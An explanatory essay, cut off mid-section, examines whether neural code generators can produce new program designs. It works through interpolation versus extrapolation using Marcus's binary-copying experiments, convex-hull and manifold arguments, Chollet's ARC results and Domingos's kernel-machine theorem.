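# Interpolation and extrapolation in code generators: can learned models produce new program designs?

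## How code generators learn, and the argument that they only interpolate

A code generator is a neural network, usually a large language model, that writes code in response to a request. Programmers use code generators through products like GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to write anything from a single line to a whole application. The networks learn from existing programs, and critics have long argued that they cannot produce a new program design, meaning a new algorithm or a new way of organising a program's parts. On this view, a neural network only interpolates, which means it answers a new case from training examples that surround it or lie near it. A new design would require extrapolation, which means answering a case outside the region the training examples cover.

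### From existing code to a working generator

Take a very small request: write a function that receives a list of numbers and returns the list with every number raised by one. In Python a correct answer is

```
def incr_list(l):
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The example comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Descendants of Codex powered GitHub Copilot.

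A language model treats a program as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as `return` or `for`. During training, it receives the beginning of a piece of code and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. For example, if a function takes a list `l` and its code so far ends with `return [i + 1 for i in`, a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to `l`.

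Codex learned from 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Present-day training sets are far larger. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model trained on trillions of tokens, including code in 370 programming languages and about 600 billion tokens of whole projects, so that the model also learns how files depend on one another. The model practises predicting the next token and filling gaps in the middle of a file, which editing requires. Both tasks reward the model for matching code that somebody has already written, which is why people suspect such models of copying.

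To write a program, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the program is finished. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Because the draws are random, the same request can yield many programs. One might name the variable `x` instead of `i`, another might build the list with a loop, and a third might crash because it tries to add 1 to the list itself.

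Researchers usually judge these samples by running them against tests. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number n of samples, counting the c that pass, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain only failures. For `incr_list`, a single sample from Codex passed with probability 0.9. If 180 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.9 and pass@2 is already 0.99. A harder problem in the same paper, undoing a simple scrambling of a string, had a success rate of 0.005, or one sample in 200. At that rate pass@1 is negligible, yet pass@100 is 0.5. Over all 164 problems in the paper's test set, HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

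The gap between those figures matters for the dispute about new designs because what a model usually writes differs from what it can write at all. Scores on HumanEval have since climbed above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), but a high score doesn't show where the solutions came from. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. They counted more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from one competition site, Codeforces.

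After next-token training, developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn reward. For code, the reward can come from tests. In the simplest scheme, an attempt at `incr_list` earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the one-line version and the version with a loop earn the same, and resemblance to existing code no longer counts directly.

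The tasks still come largely from existing code. The Qwen Team made about 800,000 of them by planting bugs in working projects, and kept a bug only if the project's tests detected it and undoing the change repaired the program. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training sequence at Amazon. The coding stage raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%. The researchers removed tasks that the model always solved and, in most stages, tasks that it never solved, so that it trained on examples it could learn from. The method therefore works mainly on programs that the model already sometimes produces.

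A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run programs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes its cycle as reading files, reasoning about the problem, editing, running tests and revising until the task is complete. An agent whose first `incr_list` crashed would receive the error message and could correct the line. Some systems add a search, in which the model proposes many variants of a program and an evaluator, a program that automatically checks or scores each one, determines which ones the model develops further. Conclusions about a model that answers in one pass do not necessarily apply to such agents.

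### Inside and outside the training data

Claims about what a generator can do "outside its training data" depend on two terms, the training distribution and its support. The training distribution is the kinds of example a model was trained on and how often each kind appears. Suppose nine out of ten functions in a toy collection of list functions add a number to each element, as `incr_list` does, and one out of ten multiplies. Those proportions are part of the distribution. The support is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing in training. Here it includes the adding and multiplying functions but not a function that sorts the list.

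A case is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training examples in kind or in frequency. A test made up half of adding and half of multiplying functions would differ from the toy collection only in frequency. A test of sorting functions would differ in kind, which is harder. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) distinguishes "density generalization", where the support stays the same but the frequencies change, from "support generalization", where all the test cases lie outside the training support. The study can separate the two because it uses a miniature programming language and lists every program in it up to a certain size. Outsiders can't do this for most leading commercial generators, because the companies keep their training collections secret. Programmers who say such a model failed because a request fell outside its training distribution are therefore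 usually guessing.

It also depends on what one compares. The wording of a program is a poor guide, because renaming a variable changes the wording but not what the program does. Researchers often compare syntax trees instead. A syntax tree represents the nested operations that a program's text describes. In `incr_list`, the `return` is at the top of the tree, the operation that builds a list is below it, and the addition `i + 1` and the loop over `l` are below that. Renaming `i` doesn't change the tree's shape. Rewriting the function with an ordinary loop gives a different tree that computes the same result, while changing `+` to `*` alters a single node and computes something else.

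### Marcus's experiment of 1998

The worry about interpolation is older than code generators. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (1998) described a learner who sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and must then decide what goes with 7. People find 7 the most plausible answer. But a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the four pairs equally well, and it gives 6. The answer therefore depends on which rules the learner is inclined to prefer.

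Marcus then tested a network on the puzzle in binary form. The network's task was to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with ten hidden units in between. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible patterns, it learned to copy them all. Next he trained a network on only the even numbers. Even numbers in binary end in 0 (six is 110, seven is 111), so the last digit was 0 in every training example. When given an odd number, such as a row of ones, this network output it with the last digit changed to 0. It still failed when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

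The reason lies in back-propagation, the method that adjusted the weights. For the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j*, the adjustment is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at *j* × activation of *a*

The adjustment to each connection leaving an input unit is likewise multiplied by that unit's activation. The last input unit was at 0 throughout training, so its connections were never adjusted and kept their random starting values. On the output side, the error signal at *j* depends only on the target and output of *j*. Training on the other nine digits, where the output equals the input, therefore did not teach the tenth output unit to copy. That unit only had to learn to give 0. Marcus calls this "training independence".

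The network's answer was a mathematically sound extension of its training data, in which the probability of a final 1 was zero. He did not call the answer a mistake, but argued that people generalise differently.

His definition of the boundary is precise, and narrower than later uses of it. A new input lies within the "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never occurred. An unseen even number is therefore inside the space, while every odd number is outside. He informally called generalising within that space interpolation and generalising beyond it extrapolation. Whether a network can generalise beyond the space also depends on how it encodes its input. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, points out that a network with a single unit for the whole number, joined by one weight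 to a single output unit, does extend the copying rule to any number, because all it can learn is what to multiply by.

One of the 1998 experiments is closer to language modeling, because the network had to predict the next word. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a", with a made-up word. People tend to complete the sentence with "blicket", but the network predicted "rose", "tulip" or no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights.

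In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Jeff Elman replied the same year that "outside the training space" conflates two cases. The first is a feature that never occurred in training. He argued that failure here is unsurprising and also happens in animals, since cats raised without horizontal stripes fail to develop the neurons that respond to them. The second, a familiar item in an unfamiliar place, is the more interesting test. He trained a word-predicting network on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 10,000 training trials, it predicted "boy" as a possible ending to "the girl talks to", because "boy" had appeared in other contexts alongside words like "girl" and "Bob". Marcus answered that Elman's case lay inside the training space and did not involve a rule like copying, in which every new input needs its own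 new output.

A new sorting algorithm in Python would use the same keywords and operators as the old ones, so by the 1998 definition it would mostly count as a new combination inside the training space, where Marcus's proof does not apply. But he did not claim that networks always succeed there. The experiment shows that a network can fit its examples perfectly and still miss the rule a person would see in them. To cover code generators, the argument needs a broader claim about what networks do with unfamiliar combinations.

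### The argument in three premises

Applied to code, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained network answers by interpolating its training samples.
2. A new program design lies outside what interpolation among known programs can reach.
3. Nothing else in the system, such as trial-and-error training, tools or search, makes up the difference.

Therefore code generators copy known program structures and fail when a task needs a new design.

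The conclusion needs all three premises, but how much each one matters depends on the system. If the system consists only of a model that was trained on next-token prediction and answers in one pass, the conclusion depends entirely on the claims about interpolation. For an agent with tests and search, most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The conclusion also has a strong form, that generators cannot produce new designs, and a weaker one, that they do it badly.

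Marcus still defends the first premise. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he wrote that the generalisations of current language models, including those trained to reason at length, "tend to break down" outside the training distribution. He nevertheless expects the models to remain useful for coding.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped invent large language models and uses a model to type about 90% of his new code, applies the argument to programming. In podcast excerpts collected in the post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026), he calls coding a "style transfer problem". He says the model interpolates between parts of its training data that solve the problem, and then between those and the syntax of the target language. He compares the result to a curve fitted to data, which shoots off in wild directions where the data end. When he asks for a design that people have not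 made many times before, he gets one that looks similar on the surface and is often a disaster. His claim is the weaker form of the argument, since he allows that a model can leave its distribution but says it "won't do it well".

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) reviews a compiler written by AI and finds nothing novel in it, which supports the second premise. He also remarks that no test suite exists for an idea nobody has had yet, which lends some support to the third. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli and Vergari (2026) make the more limited claim that when a model writes a well-known algorithm, this should be measured as retrieval from memory.

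Objections to the first premise are often geometric. Several commenters on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* point out that in very high-dimensional spaces, almost every new case falls outside the region its training examples enclose, so strict interpolation hardly ever happens. Others there reject the second premise, arguing that people invent things the same way, by combining ideas nobody has combined before. One of them adds that if "inside the training distribution" covers every possible recombination, the phrase explains nothing unless people can use it to predict failures.

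Some opponents of the third premise accept much of the first. François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning tests, holds that deep networks interpolate, in his own sense of the word, and that program search can supply what they lack. Voigt and colleagues also conclude that current types of network struggle outside their training support, and recommend combining them with search. Other opponents point to the new algorithms that AI systems found in 2025 and 2026.

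## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

Machine-learning researchers use "interpolation" in three senses. It can mean fitting every training example exactly, answering cases inside the region the training examples enclose, or answering cases close to training examples in a space the network has learned. Some critics of code generators hold that neural networks only interpolate, while some of their opponents hold that networks almost never do. Both claims can be true because the word has more than one meaning.

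### Exact fitting

In numerical mathematics, interpolating a set of points means drawing a curve through all of them. By extension, a model interpolates its training data if it makes no errors on them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) note in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that many models with zero or nearly zero training error also do almost as well as possible on new data, even when many training labels are wrong. Research on double descent also uses the word this way. In double descent, the error on new data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further.

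Exact fitting concerns only the training examples, and a network can fit those equally well whether or not it has found a pattern that carries over to new cases. Chollet (2021) demonstrates this in *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of his textbook, with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. He shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and trains a fairly small network on the result. The network fits the shuffled labels easily, but its performance on new images doesn't improve, because the labels no longer have any relation to the images. Similarly, two different rules fitted all four pairs in Marcus's number puzzle.

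The notion also suits code generators poorly. Two training files may begin with the same lines and then diverge, and no model can give both continuations a probability of 1. How closely a generator fits its training data also doesn't by itself determine how it will answer a new request.

### The convex hull

The geometric sense treats each example as a point. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Formally, a new point x lies in the hull of the points x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

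$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a model as interpolating when a new case lies in the convex hull of its training data, and as extrapolating when it doesn't. It concludes that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

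A blog post with the same title, by Laura Ruis, shows why with a small example. Four points form the corners of a square with sides of length 1, inside a larger square with sides of length 3. A random point in the larger square has a 1/9 chance of landing in the smaller one. For a cube inside a cube, the chance is 1/27, even though the smaller cube has eight corners instead of four. Each added dimension divides the chance by three. When the points come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, ten points in two dimensions are enough to give a new point a roughly even chance of falling inside their hull. In seven dimensions, it takes more than 250.

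Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem about points drawn evenly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they print it, the chance that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to the following values as d grows:

$$P(\text{inside}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points. The true threshold is far higher. The printed formula belongs to a related problem, which asks how many points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the rest. Among trillions of points, one may do so even if each has only a tiny chance. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, derived the result for a single new point. With

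$$n = \left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}$$

points, the chance of landing inside tends to e⁻ˣ. An even chance requires x ≈ 0.69, and for d = 100 that gives about 72⁵⁰, or 10⁹³ points. Correcting the formula therefore strengthens the paper's conclusion.

The exact number depends on the shape the points fill. For a cube, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid put the threshold at about 2.136ᵈ, or 10³³ for d = 100. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz proved in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) that exponentially many points also suffice for a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. A training collection of trillions of tokens contains far fewer programs than any of these numbers. But real data don't fill a ball or a cube evenly, so tests on actual data are stronger evidence.

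Interpolation can require a very large number of points even when the data vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points on a bent line, where a single number fixes each point's position. As the line wound through more dimensions, they needed exponentially more points to keep the same chance of interpolation. When they instead placed four-dimensional data on a flat slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to that space made no difference. The number of points needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds the data. In the extreme case of a circle, one angle fixes each point, yet a new point on the circle never lies in the hull of the old ones, however many there are and however close they lie.

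For real images, the researchers used MNIST and two collections of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet. They kept either a patch from the centre of each image or a blurred, shrunken version, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more dimensions. It became negligible well before they reached the full images, which have 784 dimensions in MNIST and more than 150,000 in ImageNet.

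They then repeated the count in a learned space. ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, turned each image into 512 numbers, called features, and they picked some of the features at random. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

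The shares could only be lower with all 512 features, because a point outside the hull on 30 features is also outside the hull on all 512 together.

Roozbeh Yousefzadeh had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2020), which found most test images in standard collections considerably outside the hull. A classifier divides its space into regions, one or more for each label, so its accuracy depends partly on how the borders between those regions continue beyond the training data. He thinks networks may need their very large number of adjustable weights to extend those borders well. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* extends the finding to features that trained networks extract, including the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer of a ResNet. It also reports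 that test cases hardly leave the hull in tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models.

Image classifiers do well on test images that lie outside the hull, so these results refute the claim that networks work only inside it. The results don't show that networks can handle unfamiliar inputs. An MNIST test image is another handwritten digit from the same collection as the training images, and a person would see nothing new in it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, and that the field needs better geometric definitions.

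The hull is an even poorer guide for code. One standard way to turn a program into numbers gives each position in the text a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the token there. A weighted average of zeros and ones equals 0 or 1 only if all the averaged values are the same, so a program lies in the hull of the training programs only if it is identical to one of them. By this standard, a generator extrapolates whether it renames `i` to `k` in `incr_list` or invents a sorting algorithm. Similarly, every one of Marcus's ten-digit binary patterns left out of training lies outside the hull of the training patterns, although he counted the unseen even numbers as inside the training space and only the odd ones as outside.

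The last digit never varied in Marcus's training examples, so they all lay in a flat slice of the space. His unseen even numbers also lay in that slice, but his odd numbers lay off it. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* calls this kind of step hyperpolation, which means generalising into a new dimension, for instance guessing a reasonable function of x and y after seeing only a function of x. A programmer does something similar when turning a routine that sorts numbers into one that sorts anything by a rule the caller supplies. The essay connects a lack of fundamental creativity in current AI systems to their limited ability to hyperpolate. The hull definition counts both hyperpolation and a small step past the last training point as extrapolation, so it can't distinguish between them.

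### Nearness on a learned manifold

Chollet uses "interpolate" in a different sense, which starts from the observation that almost all possible inputs are meaningless. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits, and nearly all of them look like noise. Recognisable handwritten digits occupy a tiny, connected part of that space. A slightly altered 3 is still a 3, and a 3 can turn into an 8 through small steps in which every image still looks like handwriting.

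A region of this kind is a manifold, a curved surface that has fewer dimensions than the space around it and looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. The manifold hypothesis is that all natural data, including language, lie on such surfaces. According to Chollet, deep learning works because data have this structure. A network computes a smooth function, and training gradually bends that function towards the examples. At some point before the function fits every example exactly, it comes close to the shape of the manifold. The network can then handle a new case by relating it to nearby training cases on the surface.

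"Between" therefore means between along the manifold. Averaging two digit images pixel by pixel usually produces a blur, whereas a point halfway between them along the manifold is a plausible digit. On the circle, a new point lies between its two neighbours along the curve even though it is outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues' finding is thus compatible with Chollet's claim. Their tests in learned feature spaces don't change this, because they checked for membership in the hull and not for distance. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) also responds to the hull paper and contrasts it with a long history of work in which networks had trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

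On the manifold account, interpolation works only where training examples cover the surface densely, so a network should handle cases very close to its training examples and fail on more distant ones. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the human ability to handle extreme novelty, which he attributes to abstraction and reasoning. Manning, the book's publisher, repeats the claim in its summary of *Fundamentals of machine learning* for the 2025 edition.

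Dense coverage takes a very large number of examples if the surface has many dimensions. If programs varied in m independent ways, and a network needed an example for every combination of ten values in each, it would need 10ᵐ examples, or a trillion for m = 12. The account can therefore explain the success of code generators only if useful programs vary in few independent ways, or if their variations are easy to learn separately. That is plausible for handwritten digits but a substantial assumption for programs.

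### Whether evidence could refute the manifold account

The claim that networks interpolate on a learned manifold can easily become circular. A defender can say that an unusual problem must have been near the manifold if the network solves it, and far away if the network fails. As long as success and failure are the only evidence of distance, no result can count against the claim.

To make the claim testable, a researcher has to choose in advance the space in which to measure distance, how to measure it, and the distance beyond which the network should fail. Two researchers who measure distance differently could disagree about what lies between the same two examples in the same model. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) concerns models that produce data from points in a latent space, a learned space of internal representations. A straight line between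 two points there can deviate by any amount from the shortest path, if length is measured by how much the model's output changes along the way. The claim would be refuted if the network often solved problems beyond the chosen distance, or if distance did not predict performance after accounting for problem difficulty.

Chollet has made predictions of this kind. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that a language model's ability to solve a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". As an example, he says that in the months after ChatGPT's release, people asked it which is heavier, 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers, and it answered that they weigh the same. The trick question with one kilo of each appears often on the internet, and the model gave the answer to that version.

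This failure happened very close to the training data. It counts against the idea that a network is right whenever a training example is nearby, but supports the idea that the network's answer resembles the answers to nearby training examples. Critics of code generators need the second idea, because they complain that the generators reproduce familiar designs when the task calls for a different one.

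Later models answered the question correctly, and Chollet attributes this to developers who patched the failing prompts one at a time. He may be right, but an outsider can't check this without the training data. If a critic can attribute any later success to a patch, the prediction again can't be refuted. An experimenter who knows every training example, as Voigt and colleagues do in their miniature language, can rule out that explanation.

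Chollet's ARC puzzles are a more severe test of the account. Each puzzle in the 2019 version shows three or four pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on others should help little. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet reports that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. He would expect this result from systems that retrieve and interpolate.

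In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted that o3 showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to deal with new problems. He credited test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution or adjusts itself while it works on the problem. He now limits the claim to what deep learning models can do "on their own".

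The evidence therefore ruled out the broad claim that no system built on a language model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, but not a narrower claim about models that answer without any such search. The narrower claim is still useful because it predicts a measurable difference between the two kinds of system. However, it offers little support for applying the interpolation argument to a coding agent.

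### What lies between two programs

Chollet's clearest examples are images, which change smoothly. Programs don't. Suppose one routine sorts a list in ascending order and another in descending order, and they differ in a single character:

```
if a[j] > a[j+1]:
if a[j] < a[j+1]:
```

Computers store characters as numbers. In the standard code, `<` is 60 and `>` is 62. Averaging the two working sorting routines character by character changes only the comparison sign, which becomes character 61, `=`. The result has a syntax error, so Python can't run it.

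Averaging learned representations is more promising. One network could turn each routine into a list of numbers, and a second could turn the average of the two lists back into text. If the second network had learned to produce only valid code, the result would at least run. Work on other kinds of data gives some reason to think this approach could succeed. *Manifold Mixup* proposes training networks on averages of their internal representations of two examples, on the reasoning that such averages should fall in meaningful regions of the learned space. It cites the discovery that word representations support a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen".

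Neither result is about programs. Programs raise a difficulty that pictures don't, because some pairs of programs, such as one that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order, have no natural behaviour halfway between them. The output has to change abruptly somewhere along the path between these two routines in a learned space. The midpoint might decode to either of the originals, to a routine that lets the caller choose the order, or to something that runs but doesn't sort, and its position between the two doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes.

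Chollet treats code as a hard case for his account. He distinguishes comparing things by similarity from finding parts that match exactly. Networks do the first well, while programmers use the second to notice that two functions share a structure. His example is a network that sorts numbers directly. It would need a massive amount of data to sort lists of five and would still make occasional mistakes. It would also need retraining for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort lists of any length.

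A code generator writes a few lines of Python to sort the list instead of sorting it itself, and those lines also work on completely new lists. The example therefore doesn't establish a limit on code generators, because an interpolating network can output a program that doesn't interpolate. Whether the network can write a *new* program of this kind depends on the structure of the space of programs, and Chollet is less pessimistic about this than many who use his argument. He grants that each program may be discrete, but thinks that the set of useful programs "may look a lot like a continuous manifold". He expects networks to develop an intuition for where good programs lie and to guide a search for them.

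A generator might also go beyond its examples by splicing familiar pieces together. It writes a program token by token rather than averaging whole programs. If its training data contain both versions of the sorting routine equally often, it may average them by giving `<` and `>` a probability of one half each, but it then writes one or the other.

A long series of familiar steps can produce an unfamiliar program. If a program has 50 places with two options each, all common in the training data, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Most would be useless, and the count doesn't show that a model picks out the good ones. Chollet wrote in 2025 that language models can retrieve memorised functions but can't yet recombine them on the fly into new programs. Experiments can settle that claim, but it doesn't follow from the fact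 that each step stays close to the training data.

### The sense each premise needs

The first premise is that a trained network answers by interpolating its training samples. Here, "interpolating" has to mean staying near those samples on a learned manifold. If it meant fitting the samples exactly, the premise would have no bearing on new requests, and if it meant staying within their convex hull, the premise would be false for nearly every input. To avoid circularity, defenders of the premise also have to measure nearness independently of the network's success. The premise then predicts that answers resemble those to nearby training cases and get worse as the distance grows.

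The second premise holds that interpolation among known programs cannot reach a new program design. It uses the same sense of nearness as the first premise, but applies it to the programs a generator writes instead of the requests it receives. A familiar request can call for an unfamiliar program, as when someone asks for a faster way to sort. The distance must also reflect the program's algorithm and organisation, since a measure based on the hull would count a program as a new design whenever a variable was renamed. Measuring such a distance is a separate problem. Because generators write token by token, the premise must also cover programs spliced together from familiar pieces, as well as averages of two known programs.

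The third premise is that no other part of the system produces the programs that the model would practically never write in a single pass. For a system with trial-and-error training, tools or search, distance is still measured from the original training programs. If programs found by the search counted as known examples, every new design would become an interpolation as soon as the system found it.

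## Whether training makes a network interpolate

The first premise, that networks interpolate, needs an independent measure of nearness. Pedro Domingos (2020) derived one from the training process in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. His theorem is the closest thing to a proof of the premise, but it does not establish whether a network copies the answers to nearby examples or has learned a rule that also works far from them. Experiments have found networks of both kinds.

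### A weighted sum over training examples

A kernel machine is an older learning method that compares a new case with stored training examples. A function called a kernel, K, measures how similar two inputs are, and the machine's answer is a weighted sum of similarities:

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i) + b$$

Here x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and aᵢ is the weight on example i. If K shrinks quickly with distance, only nearby examples matter, and the machine interpolates in the sense the premise requires.

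Domingos proved that any network trained by gradient descent has approximately this form. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, calculates how the loss, a measure of the total error on the training examples, would change with each of the network's weights. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

The kernel in the theorem compares sensitivities. For a given input x, the gradient ∇y(x) lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. Two inputs count as similar if the same weight changes would push both outputs in the same direction. The path kernel adds up this similarity over the whole course of training:

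$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla y(x) \cdot \nabla y(x')\, dt$$

The derivation needs little more than the chain rule. If the training steps are very small, the weights w follow dw/dt = −∇L, where L is the loss. The output on x then changes at the rate ∇y(x) · dw/dt. Because L is a sum over training examples, its gradient is a sum too, and substituting it gives

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i \; \nabla y(x) \cdot \nabla y(x_i)$$

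where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output on example i. At every moment, each training example therefore pushes the output on x by an amount that depends on the example's error signal and its similarity to x. Adding up these pushes from the start of training to the end gives the formula. The term b is the output of the network before training, and aᵢ is the average error signal of example i, with the sign reversed.

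Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new cases with it. He thought this explained why their performance can fall quickly as a case moves away from the nearest training example. He also doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of its data.

Real training takes steps of finite size on random batches of examples, and usually adjusts the step for each weight. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to these methods, including the widely used Adam. Their version assumes that the network is a smooth function of its weights, and it holds for the network's expected output with an error proportional to the step size. The idealised steps in the original proof are therefore not its main weakness. For a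 code generator, the output in the formula is the score of one possible next token, so the theorem describes each token separately rather than the finished program.

### Why the formula does not imply copying

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are fixed once training ends. In Domingos's formula they change with the new input x, because each aᵢ is an average weighted by similarity to x. The term b also changes with x. Domingos acknowledges both points in a remark after the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found the varying coefficients difficult to interpret. If the coefficients could vary freely, the formula would be trivial, because even with a single training example, setting a₁ = (y(x) − b)/K(x, x₁) reproduces any function y wherever K isn't zero. The derivation does restrict the coefficients, but the formula resembles a kernel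 machine less closely than Domingos's title suggests.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed this defect for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for next-token prediction. They followed the actual training steps and initialized the last layer to zero so that b was the same for every input. This gave a true kernel machine with fixed coefficients. It matched the network's output to within rounding error on a test problem with three clusters of points.

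The training points' contributions to an answer were not proportional to their distance from the test point, and the network's confidence stayed high far from its data in most directions. So even an exact kernel machine need not rely on the training examples nearest the test point.

Training shapes the measure of similarity between examples. Guo and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside it. A test point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance included both classes, but its nearest neighbours by gradient similarity increasingly belonged to one class as training went on. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close together in gradient space however far apart they are on the axis.

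Similarity to a training example can even grow with distance from it. For example, a network with a single weight, y = wx, might start at w = 0 and train on one example, in which the input 1 should give the output 1. The gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so the input 1,000 is a thousand times as "similar" to the training example as the example is to itself. Training moves w to 1, and the network then outputs 1,000 for the input 1,000. The answer is a weighted sum over training examples, as the theorem requires, yet the network has extended a rule far beyond its data. Marcus's network that used one unit to represent the whole number did the same.

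The theorem therefore shows that every answer is built from the contributions of training examples and the network's starting state, but not that an answer resembles the answers to nearby examples. Whether it does depends on the similarity the network has learned, which researchers can measure. Guo and colleagues measured it in a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones. The network recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9, and its accuracy tended to be higher where the gradient similarity to the training images was higher. This supports the premise, although only for a small image classifier.

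### Beyond the edge of the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what networks do outside the support of their training data. They first examined networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As the input moves away from the origin in any direction, the output of such a network soon becomes linear. They proved this for two-layer networks under idealised conditions, including infinite width. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in output outside the training range.

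A ReLU network can thus fit part of a parabola well and still miss the rest. Its output continues in a straight line rather than in the wild directions Howard describes, so it can extrapolate a straight-line rule correctly if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors grew much larger.

Guo and colleagues trained a network with six ReLU units on points from the line y = 2x + 1, with x between 0 and 1.98. One unit switched on only above x = 2, so it was never active during training and its weights never changed. When test inputs went beyond 2, the unit switched on with its initial weights and raised the error. This is nearly the same fault as in Marcus's copying experiment.

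More complex tasks can also be learnable beyond the data if part of the solution is already in the network's structure. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route to each point u in a road network by repeating one update:

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \left[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\right]$$

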